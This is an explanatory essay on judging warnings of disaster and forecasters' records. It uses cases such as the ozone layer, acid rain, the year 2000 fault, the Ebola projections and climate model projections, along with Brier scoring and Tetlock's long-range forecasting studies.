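Eighty-one years without a nuclear war may mean that the danger was small, or that people were frightened enough to prevent one. Any warning that leads people to act is hard to judge for the same reason, because the better their response works, the more mistaken the warning looks.

The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, describes a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and rush to take out their money. A footnote mentions the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" (now better known as a self-defeating prophecy), which changes people's behaviour so much that it doesn't come true. Both kinds depend on people being able to affect the outcome. As Merton points out, predictions of the return of Halley's comet don't influence its orbit. A warning about a volcano can't stop the eruption,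 but it can make a forecast of 10,000 deaths wrong if people leave in time.

*Democratic Alarmism* discusses the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who thinks scaremongering that works will always look unfounded afterwards. His example is AIDS. Governments in rich countries ran alarming campaigns and broadly contained the disease, and people then accused them of exaggerating. Giddens replied that the continuing spread of AIDS around the world proved the governments right. The spread is good evidence that AIDS was dangerous, although rich countries also differed from poorer ones in health care and many other ways. It doesn't show that governments needed to exaggerate, since an accurate warning can also prevent a disaster.

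### Three probabilities in one warning

Suppose there is a 70% chance that a government will act against some danger. If it acts, the chance of disaster is 2%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 30%. The overall probability is:

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.014 + 0.09 = 0.104, or 10.4%

A newspaper could take 30%, 10.4% or 2% from the same analysis for its headline. The 30% applies if the government does nothing and the 2% if it acts, so a headline using either figure needs to state the condition. Only the 10.4% is a forecast, and most of it comes from the chance that the government does nothing.

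Publishing a warning can change the probability of the catastrophe. If the government had only a 20% chance of acting before the warning, the overall probability was 24.4% at that point. If a scientist published that figure and this raised the chance of action to 70%, the figure would be out of date. Publishing the probability of catastrophe with action and without it, along with the chance of action, is therefore more useful, because readers can update the forecast themselves once the government decides whether to act.

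### Why a quiet outcome settles so little

Imagine a sceptic disagrees with these figures and thinks the chance of disaster is only 2% without action and 1% with it. The government acts, and nothing happens.

| | Chance of a quiet outcome if the warner is right | Chance if the sceptic is right |
|---|---|---|
| The government acts | 98% | 99% |
| The government does nothing | 70% | 98% |

Someone who at first thought the sceptic and the person who gave the warning were equally likely to be right should now give the sceptic a 50.3% chance, almost no change. Even if the government had done nothing, the absence of a catastrophe would have raised the sceptic's chance only to 58%.

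Places that didn't act provide much better evidence, especially if there are several of them. If ten countries ignored the warning and their risks were independent, the chance that all ten would escape is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, by the warner's estimate and 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, by the sceptic's. If all ten escaped, that would therefore be strong evidence for the sceptic, whereas three or four disasters would be strong evidence for the warner.

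Sometimes no place shows what would have happened without action, because everyone acted or because the danger affects the whole planet. People can still check whether the action interrupted one of the steps by which the cause was supposed to do harm. They can also model the world without the policy, but this requires an assumption about what people would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe. Estimates of how much of the fall in projected warming is real progress have the same weakness.

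### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, threatened the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the chemicals responsible.

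In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a "world avoided" in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes, where most Europeans and Americans live.

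The 67% figure depends heavily on the assumed growth. At 3% a year, production increases more than tenfold in 80 years, and people would probably have cut back long before then as the damage became obvious. The simulation is good evidence of the damage the chemicals could do, but weaker evidence that people would have kept increasing production without the treaty.

A shorter simulation avoids most of this problem. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues, 2015) estimated that without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013. It also found that in the weather of 2011, a deep ozone hole would have formed over the Arctic, and that ozone loss over the northern middle latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15%.

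The treaty doesn't explain every change in the hole, though. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the United Nations weather agency (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere announced in November (NOAA, 2026). The treaty was still working, but the winds that circle Antarctica and trap cold air were unusually strong in 2026. Clouds form in that cold air, and chlorine and bromine destroy ozone on them. The 2026 hole averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season, and a NASA scientist estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

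We can't observe an Earth without the treaty, so *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) used the pattern of ozone changes to separate the treaty's effect from the weather. It compared satellite measurements of how ozone had changed since 2005, in each month and at each height, with simulations in which the harmful chemicals declined, and the two patterns matched. Natural variation can easily produce one good year, but it is much less likely to reproduce the whole pattern.

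The warning about CFCs was well supported, and the treaty is the main reason the worst damage never came. The ozone layer has not fully recovered, though. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that ozone over the Antarctic will return to 1980 levels around 2066 if current policies remain in place.

### Acid rain

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which can turn into acids and fall as rain. In 1980 the US government authorised the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) to find out how much harm this was doing. *No Pap* (1990), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, reported that after ten years and $500 million the programme had found that only 4% of the lakes it sampled were acidic. Industrial pollution had caused most of the acidity, but there was no evidence that acid rain harmed crops.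 Reason concluded that acid rain "still isn't much of a problem".

The Bangor Daily News gave a more worrying account of the programme's final draft. It reported that hundreds of lakes and streams needed pollution controls to recover, and that acid rain was damaging red spruce at high elevations, eroding buildings and reducing visibility across much of the East. Both accounts can be accurate, because a small percentage of a region's lakes can still be hundreds.

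Congress passed a law in 1990 to reduce the pollution. Clean Air Task Force's *Unfinished Business* (2001) describes the law's target as a 50% cut in sulphur dioxide, or 10 million tons. This law can't explain why American farms escaped damage, because the programme had looked for crop damage in the 1980s, before the law existed. Earlier pollution rules may have helped, but a warning of widespread crop damage at the pollution levels of the 1980s was wrong.

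There is also little sign that a catastrophe was about to happen. The programme's interim report found that an abrupt increase in damage to crops, forests and lakes was unlikely at the level of emissions at the time, according to *Federal report on acid rain draws criticism*, an article in Science. Critics disputed this report, and the final draft found more harm to forests. According to Hansen and Tickner, the programme judged in 1996 that most forests were not known to be suffering, but that damage might spread beyond the sensitive mountain forests if the pollution continued.

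The law does explain much of the later fall in pollution. By the time of NAPAP (2011), power plants had cut their emissions by far more than the law required, and at a fraction of the predicted cost, according to the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*. Opponents had warned that controls could cost up to $5 billion a year. Warnings about the cost of preventing a disaster can also be exaggerated, and they deserve the same checks.

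In 1990, the evidence supported the warning that acid rain was harming sensitive lakes and mountain forests and would keep harming them. Anyone who still said that acid rain was ruining the nation's crops was being alarmist.

### The year 2000 computer fault

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s some people warned that banks, power stations and air traffic control would fail when 2000 began. Governments and companies spent about $100 billion on repairs in the United States alone, by an official estimate. A few systems failed in January 2000, but most of the faults were minor and there was no general breakdown.

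Unlike the ozone layer, this case allows a comparison with places that did much less. People often mention Italy, Russia and South Korea, which spent far less than the United States or started late, and also had few serious problems. If each poorly prepared country had faced a high risk of collapse, we would expect some of them to have collapsed.

The comparison would be stronger if the countries had prepared independently. They bought much of their software and equipment from the same international companies, so an Italian bank could benefit from a repair that an American manufacturer had already paid for. Some of the countries that spent little also relied less on computers, and countries that started late still had time to fix their most important systems. The comparison doesn't show what would have happened if nobody anywhere had acted.

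The mechanism provides better evidence about individual machines. Programmers could set a computer's clock forward to January 2000 and see what went wrong. When a payroll program failed this test and they repaired it, the repair was a good explanation for why people got paid that January. But the failure of a payroll program in a test doesn't show that a national blackout was likely.

Repairs therefore explain why many individual systems kept working, but they don't explain well why countries that made few repairs also avoided disaster. The warning that unrepaired programs would fail was right, but the prediction that society would collapse in any country that didn't prepare thoroughly looks badly exaggerated. Some of the money probably went on faults that people could have fixed cheaply when they appeared.

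### 1.4 million cases of Ebola

In September 2014, the CDC published a projection of the Ebola epidemic in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Its lead author was Martin Meltzer, whose flu estimates newspapers had mistaken for a prediction ten years earlier. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) calculated that the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if there were no further interventions and people didn't change their behaviour. Meltzer's team thought only about two in five cases were being reported, so they also gave a corrected figure of 1.4 million, which would have been 14% of the population, according to KFF's *Measuring the Impact of Ebola* (2014).

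By the end of the epidemic in 2016, the two countries had reported about 25,000 cases. The CDC's comparable figure, 550,000, was 22 times too high. Its figure of 1.4 million was 56 times the final count, but it included unreported cases, which the final count leaves out.

Part of that gap comes from repeated doubling, which magnifies small differences in the growth rate. Meltzer and colleagues expected Liberia to have about 6,000 cases by 30 September and found that the number was doubling every 15 to 20 days. Over the 112 days left until 20 January, doubling every 20 days would give about 290,000 cases, while doubling every 15 days would give about 1.1 million, equal to a quarter of Liberia's population. The researchers suggested that it might be better to project only about three months ahead, but their final date was almost five months after their data ended in late August.

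Meltzer and colleagues also explained how to stop the epidemic. A patient in a treatment unit would infect fewer than one other person on average, so the outbreak would shrink once about 70% of patients were in such units or isolated safely elsewhere, with safe burials for those who died. They calculated that the epidemic would then be almost over by 20 January. In another simulation, starting to expand the treatment units a month later roughly tripled the peak number of new cases a day, from 1,335 to 4,178.

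More isolation and safer burials are a good explanation for why the epidemic ended, because they interrupted the spread of the virus. But foreign aid doesn't deserve credit for preventing all of the 525,000 missing cases. Cases in Liberia were already falling before most of the treatment units that American soldiers built there had opened. Local people had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and many of them would probably have done so without a projection from Atlanta, because they could see their neighbours dying. Assuming "no change in behaviour" was useful for showing what could happen if nobody acted, but frightened people were never likely to carry on as before.

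Other researchers recognised this at the time. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, for instance, used a model that allowed the rates of hospital treatment and safe burial to change over time. *Modeling the impact of interventions on an epidemic of Ebola* made bleaker forecasts, which ran to the end of 2014 with no sign of a peak. It found that better contact tracing and infection control would not be enough to halt the epidemic. The epidemic did end, so either those measures worked better than the model allowed or other changes helped to stop it.

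The CDC's projection wasn't alarmist, because the CDC stated the condition it depended on and added that the higher figures would become "very unlikely" as help arrived. The headline of International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) was alarmist, because it left out the condition and said the CDC had "predicted" 1.4 million cases. The article included the condition and noted that the CDC's director doubted the worst would happen.

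### Crediting every failed prediction to the warning

People can abuse the idea of a self-defeating prophecy by claiming that if the disaster comes, the warner was right, and if it doesn't, the warning must have prevented it. Every outcome then counts as a success, so a record of successes is not evidence that the warner's predictions are reliable.

Anyone who claims that their warning helped prevent a catastrophe should be able to name an action that came after the warning, interrupted the mechanism they described and was large enough to matter. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 forecast of mass famine in the 1970s fails this test. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve despite any emergency programme, so a successful programme doesn't excuse the failed forecast. The plant breeding that led to much larger wheat harvests also began in the 1940s, long before his book.

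When a government acts on an accurate warning and no disaster follows, the action may still not have prevented one. In the earlier example, the chance of disaster was 30% without action and 2% with it. Out of 100 cases in which the government acts, about 98 end without a disaster. About 70 of those would have ended that way anyway, and the policy prevented a disaster in the other 28. So when no disaster follows, there is only about a 29% chance that the policy prevented one. The policy may still have been well worth adopting, but it is much safer to say that it reduced a serious risk than that it prevented a disaster.

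### Why risk under a policy is not the policy's effect

We can subtract 2% from 30% and conclude that the policy lowers the risk by 28 percentage points only if everything else is the same in both cases. Often it isn't, because governments tend to adopt strong policies when the danger already looks greater.

Suppose that 1,000 disease outbreaks are dangerous and 1,000 are mild, and that an emergency policy always halves the risk of disaster. Governments use the policy in 90% of the dangerous outbreaks but only 10% of the mild ones.

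| | Disasters with the policy | Disasters without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous outbreaks | 180 of 900 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Mild outbreaks | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| All outbreaks | 181 of 1,000 (18.1%) | 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) |

In the bottom row, disasters are about three times as common with the policy as without it, even though the policy halved the risk in every outbreak. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the policy caused disasters.

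The same thing can happen when people ask forecasters for conditional probabilities. If a forecaster learns that a government has closed every school in the country, they may raise their estimate of the death toll because the government has probably seen something frightening, even if they don't believe that closing schools kills people. The error can also run the other way. Rich and well-run countries may be more likely both to adopt a policy and to escape disaster for other reasons, which makes the policy look better than it is.

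To measure a policy's effect, people need to compare cases that looked equally dangerous before anyone decided whether to adopt it, as in the first two rows of the table. A forecaster can get closer to the same answer by imagining that the government decided by tossing a coin. The result of the toss would be unrelated to the danger, so any remaining difference between the two probabilities would be the effect of the policy.

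## Checking the forecaster's record

Many of the probabilities in a warning, such as the chance that a government will act, are someone's judgement, so it helps to know how good that person's earlier judgements were. A single forecast rarely shows this, because a 10% chance of an epidemic could be a sound estimate whether or not the epidemic happens. A long list of forecasts is more informative if each one came with a probability and a date.

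### Scoring a set of forecasts

Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that would have done better by saying 50% every time.

The squaring matters because it rewards people for saying what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but announces *f*, the score they should expect is:

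*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the term before it is smallest when *f* equals *p*. Without the squaring, forecasters would score better by exaggerating. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect an average gap between forecast and outcome of 0.42 after saying 70%, but only 0.30 after saying 100%.

A Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Suppose three people forecast famines in 100 countries, and famines occur in 18 of them. Ann knows only the base rate and gives every country an 18% chance. Ben picks out ten countries as especially vulnerable. Cara picks out the same ten but thinks the danger is high almost everywhere.

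| | Forecast for the ten vulnerable countries (nine had famines) | Forecast for the other 90 countries (nine had famines) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 18% | 18% | 0.148 |
| Ben | 90% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Cara | 60% | 40% | 0.180 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't discriminate at all. Ben does well on both counts. Cara discriminates exactly as well as Ben, because she ranks the countries in the same order, but she is badly calibrated. Famines struck only 10% of the countries she gave a 40% chance of famine.

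Researchers can split the score into these parts:

Brier score = miscalibration + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty, here 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148, depends only on how common the event is. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate the cases where the event happened from those where it didn't. Ben's score is 0 + 0.148 − 0.058 = 0.090, and Cara's is 0.090 + 0.148 − 0.058 = 0.180.

A forecaster who exaggerates most dangers may still know where the danger is greatest. Cara has the worst score of the three, but a charity deciding where to send grain would learn more from her forecasts than from Ann's. Anyone who knew Cara's record could also correct her numbers by reading her 40% as 10% and her 60% as 90%.

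Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. If only 2% of the events in a set happen, somebody who always says 0% scores 0.02, while the best anyone can expect on fair coin tosses is 0.25. Sergeant Finley's critic similarly showed that never forecasting a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. A record therefore means little until someone compares it with a simple rule applied to the same questions, such as predicting no change or extending the current trend.

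The Brier score is also a weak test of forecasts about very unlikely disasters. If a war breaks out that Ann thought 1% likely and Ben thought 0.01% likely, they score 0.98 and 1.00, although Ann's estimate was a hundred times higher. The logarithmic score, which is −ln(*f*) when an event given probability *f* happens, separates them much more clearly, giving Ann 4.6 and Ben 9.2. A forecaster who gave the war no chance at all would get an infinitely bad score. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) recommends this rule for extreme catastrophes because it heavily penalizes dismissing one.

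### Why twenty quiet outcomes prove little

Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty independent disasters a 5% chance, a critic gives each a 1% chance, and none of them happens. The chance of this result is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, if the forecaster is right, and 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, if the critic is right.

| Quiet outcomes in a row | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 5% | Ratio |
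|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 2.3 |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 7.9 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 62 |

Someone who first thought the forecaster and the critic equally likely to be right should give the critic a 70% chance after twenty outcomes without a disaster, and a 98% chance after a hundred. The first twenty favour the critic by a factor of about 2.3. If exactly one of them had been a disaster, they would have favoured the forecaster by almost the same factor.

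Checking forecasts of smaller probabilities takes a far longer record. A hundred forecasts in a row without a disaster are only about 2.5 times as likely if the true rate is 0.1% as if it is 1%. It would take roughly 450 to make them 60 times as likely. Hardly anyone has made that many independent forecasts about disasters.

Luck can also produce an impressive record if enough people are guessing. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one will get all ten right. A commentator whom newspapers introduce as "the man who predicted the last crash" may have been lucky in the same way. To judge whether he was, readers need the rest of his predictions, including any crashes he predicted that didn't happen.

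### Why old forecasts teach so little

The best evidence about forecasts for 2050 would be a large set of old forecasts for 2000 or 2020. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for such evidence for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust forecasts for ten or more years ahead. He searched for studies that had scored large collections of old forecasts, and commissioned a new study, but concluded it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

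Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Other forecasts from that year were for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Some forecasts were precise enough to score, such as one from 1980 that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 (it was about 6.1 billion). Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. To check another 1980 forecast, that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, the researchers had to do some guesswork because their sources had no figures for exactly that year.

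Most forecasters also gave no probabilities. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is an excellent result if they were 50% sure of each, but a terrible one if they were 90% sure. Muehlhauser also usually couldn't tell how hard the questions had been, because nobody had recorded simple trend extrapolations or the predictions of ordinary educated people for comparison. As far as he could tell, even the organisers of the most prominent forecasting exercises never checked the results, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

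Muehlhauser's review shows that the evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts was poor in 2019, not that such forecasts are usually wrong. He noticed that both sides relied on anecdotes, with believers in long-range forecasting listing a few predictions that look brilliant in hindsight and skeptics listing a few embarrassing ones.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years later

Better evidence came out in 2023. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that certain borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. By 2022, Tetlock and colleagues could score all the forecasts.

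The researchers deliberately chose events that were uncommon but not extremely rare. Each year's list had 21 nuclear candidates. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, so five of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) had the answer "yes" within 25 years. Nine of the 40 border questions (23%) did too.

The "experts" in this table are the people who specialised in the subject, and the others were also highly educated. The "base rate" rule forecasts every case using the frequency that later turned out to be correct, which nobody could have known in advance.

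| Brier score | Always predict no change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

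The forecasters beat both simple rules at 10 and 25 years, so long-range forecasting isn't always hopeless. The experts had a clear advantage on questions about nuclear weapons but not on those about borders.

The difference came from discrimination, as the nuclear experts were much better at telling which countries would get the bomb. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that got it within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts. All the groups were well calibrated, with miscalibration scores of 0.002 or 0.003.

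In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measured discrimination directly. They calculated the chance that a case where the event happened had received a higher forecast than a case where it didn't, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Between the 5-year and the 25-year forecasts, the nuclear experts' score fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, and the non-experts' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the forecasters' score fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

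One explanation, from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, is that a country needs specific things to build a nuclear bomb, including the technology, the money and leaders who think it is worth the sanctions. Experts can check for these. Borders change for many unrelated reasons, so someone who understands secession in Sudan may know little about Ukraine.

When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. The researchers had suspected the opposite, that experts would exaggerate the dangers that made their own work important. Forecasters as a whole overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years by about six percentage points but underestimated border changes by about three. The same people can therefore be slightly alarmist about one danger and complacent about another.

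The study has serious weaknesses. It included only 15 nuclear experts across the two years. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all the answers were zero. The list also included some easy cases, such as Sweden and Brazil. The biggest doubtful case was Iran, which the experts gave a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power within 25 years. Counting Iran as a nuclear power would not have removed the experts' advantage. Adding Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya would not have removed it either, though it would have made everyone's scores much worse.

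Readers can use one of the study's checks without waiting 25 years. A constant risk of 10% every five years comes to about 41% over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵), so someone who forecasts 10% for five years and 15% for 25 must either expect the danger to fall sharply or not have considered how the two forecasts fit together. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their longer forecasts too little to match a constant risk. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula, though their lead was not statistically clear.

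### One history can't settle the risk of nuclear war

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear experts gave 5% over 10 years and 11% over 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse with the same reasoning if someone had.

Tetlock and colleagues admit that they will never know whether the yearly risk in that period was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 quiet years would be about 28%. The experts' good record also doesn't support a different estimate for the rest of the century, because both groups gave roughly the same estimate for 100 years, 40% and 42%.

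### The 2022 tournament

Ordinary forecasting tournaments, which reward people for accuracy, don't suit questions about human extinction. A forecast about 2100, for example, can't be scored soon enough to reward the forecaster. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point to this slow feedback and to the lack of good short-term substitutes for the outcomes that matter.

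The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get round this with its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for four months. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the tournament rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's mind much, despite the incentive to share their best arguments.

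In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions, out of 172 in an existential risk forecasting tournament, whose answers had become known. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them near the third percentile of the tournament.

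However, individual participants did no better than a rule that always predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so these simple rules scored well. This limits what the scores can show about catastrophes, because a rule that gives every disaster zero probability will score very well as long as none happens.

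The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it was also more accurate than predicting no change, but it was no more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

The largest errors were about technology, and they went in opposite directions. The institute looked at how much probability people had assigned to the results AI systems actually achieved.

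| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so, but overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

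The experts may have done better than the superforecasters on AI because they were more optimistic about technology in general, not because they understood AI better. If so, their record on AI is less reason to trust their long-range warnings. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made them look better on AI and worse on hydrogen. The four AI results are also weaker evidence than four separate mistakes would be, because one underestimate of how fast AI would improve would have produced all of them.

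The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-range risks. When it divided participants into four groups by accuracy, the most and least accurate groups did not clearly differ in how worried they were about 2100. The scores so far therefore give no reason to prefer the worried participants' views or the unworried participants' views, though they don't show that both are equally right.

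The next group of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. The results should show whether people who forecast well over eight years have different views about the distant future, which the 38 shorter-term questions couldn't show.

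### Climate models as forecasters

Climate models have a longer record than most human forecasters. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observed rate of warming within the margin of uncertainty, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

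They also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69, which roughly corresponds to getting the rate of warming wrong by 30%. That is impressive for the early 1970s projections, because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for several decades, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have wrongly predicted further cooling.

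A projection can miss because the model gets the physics wrong or because people emit more or less than it assumed. Modellers can't reasonably be expected to predict economic growth and climate laws, so Hausfather and colleagues also tested the physics separately. They divided the warming by the increase in heating (in watts per square metre) and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

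implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in heating

On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with what happened.

The best-known example is the set of projections that NASA scientist James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1988, the year he testified about them to Congress. They used three scenarios. Emissions grew very fast in Scenario A, and people cut them drastically in Scenario C. Scenario B was in between, and Hansen's team called it "perhaps the most plausible".

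Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than the world had experienced by 2017. It also assumed that heating would increase 27% faster than it did, mainly because of methane and halocarbons, the group of gases that includes the CFCs controlled by the Montreal Protocol. Allowing for this gives:

1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21

For the same increase in heating, Hansen's model warmed about 21% more than the real planet, a difference within the uncertainty of the measurements. More than half of the original error came from the assumed emissions.

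RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a page that climate scientists updated in January 2026, compares the three scenarios with temperatures since 1984.

| | Warming per decade since 1984 |
|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.35°C |
| Scenario B | 0.29°C |
| Observed | 0.23°C |
| Scenario C | 0.15°C |

Scenario B is about 26% too warm in this comparison, which covers different years from the earlier one. Warming has sped up. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) estimates that human activity warmed the planet at a rate of 0.27°C a decade between 2016 and 2025. That is close to Scenario B's average rate, but the match doesn't make the scenario's assumptions about methane and CFCs correct.

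Critics and defenders of Hansen mostly disagree about which claim to score. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of Hausfather's study, wrote in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that past models did "remarkably well" after a correction for small errors in the assumed heating. Roger Pielke replied in the comments that the study had confirmed what had long been obvious, that Hansen's forecasts were too warm. But he agreed that nobody should blame Hansen for failing to predict energy use or policy.

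A member of Congress who took Scenario B as a forecast in 1988 would have expected too much warming, so Pielke has a point. But the model gave a fairly good estimate of how much warming a given amount of greenhouse gas would cause. That estimate matters more for judging today's models, because governments use them to compare different emissions paths.

### Models that were right for the wrong reasons

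Checking the physics separately can also expose lucky projections. In 1970 the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell projected the warming of the next three decades very accurately, with a skill score of 0.91. But his model was too sensitive to greenhouse gases, and he assumed too small an increase in heating, so the two errors cancelled out. His score for the physics alone was only 0.41. Several other models of the early 1970s had the same two errors because they left out the time the oceans take to warm and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.

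Scientists have also underestimated warming. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider's 1971 projection was far too low, with a skill score of 0.19. Schneider identified the problem in 1975 and contributed to a much better projection in 1981. A forecaster who publishes a correction deserves more trust than one who explains away every miss.

The correction for emissions assumes that temperature rises in proportion to heating, which works if heating grows steadily. But in Scenario C, heating stopped growing after 2000 while the oceans were still warming in response to earlier heating. The method therefore made the model look too sensitive, even though the same model passed the test under Scenarios A and B. Forecasts also pass more easily when the record is short. The IPCC's 2001 projection had a skill score of 0.81, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.15 to 0.98 because there were only 16 years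 of data.

The 17 projections all concern the same planet and largely the same decades, so they don't amount to 17 independent successes. They also cover only average surface temperature. Models can predict that well and other quantities less well, such as Earth's energy imbalance, which has grown faster than models projected.

The record also comes from older models than the ones scientists use now. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), which proposes a new way to score climate models, notes that projections could be truly tested only decades later, long after newer models had replaced the ones that made them. Modellers can instead run a new model over past decades, but they may already have adjusted it using what they know about those decades. Selecting models can raise a similar problem. RealClimate shows that the latest models match observed temperatures well once it removes those that are too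 sensitive by the IPCC's 2021 assessment. But the IPCC based that assessment partly on observed warming, so the match is partly a result of how the models were selected.

The old projections are still good evidence for the basic method. Both simple and complicated models predicted the approximate rate of warming years in advance by calculating how much heat the extra greenhouse gases would trap. It is therefore wrong to say that climate models have always exaggerated global warming, though their record doesn't prove any particular projection for 2100.

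### What a good short-range record is worth

A good record is a reason to trust a forecaster on similar questions over similar periods. If someone has given a hundred or more warnings of a 10% chance of an epidemic in the coming year, and about a tenth of them have come true, health officials should treat the next such warning as a chance of roughly 10%. They have much less reason to trust the same person about a war next year, and less still about an epidemic that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100.

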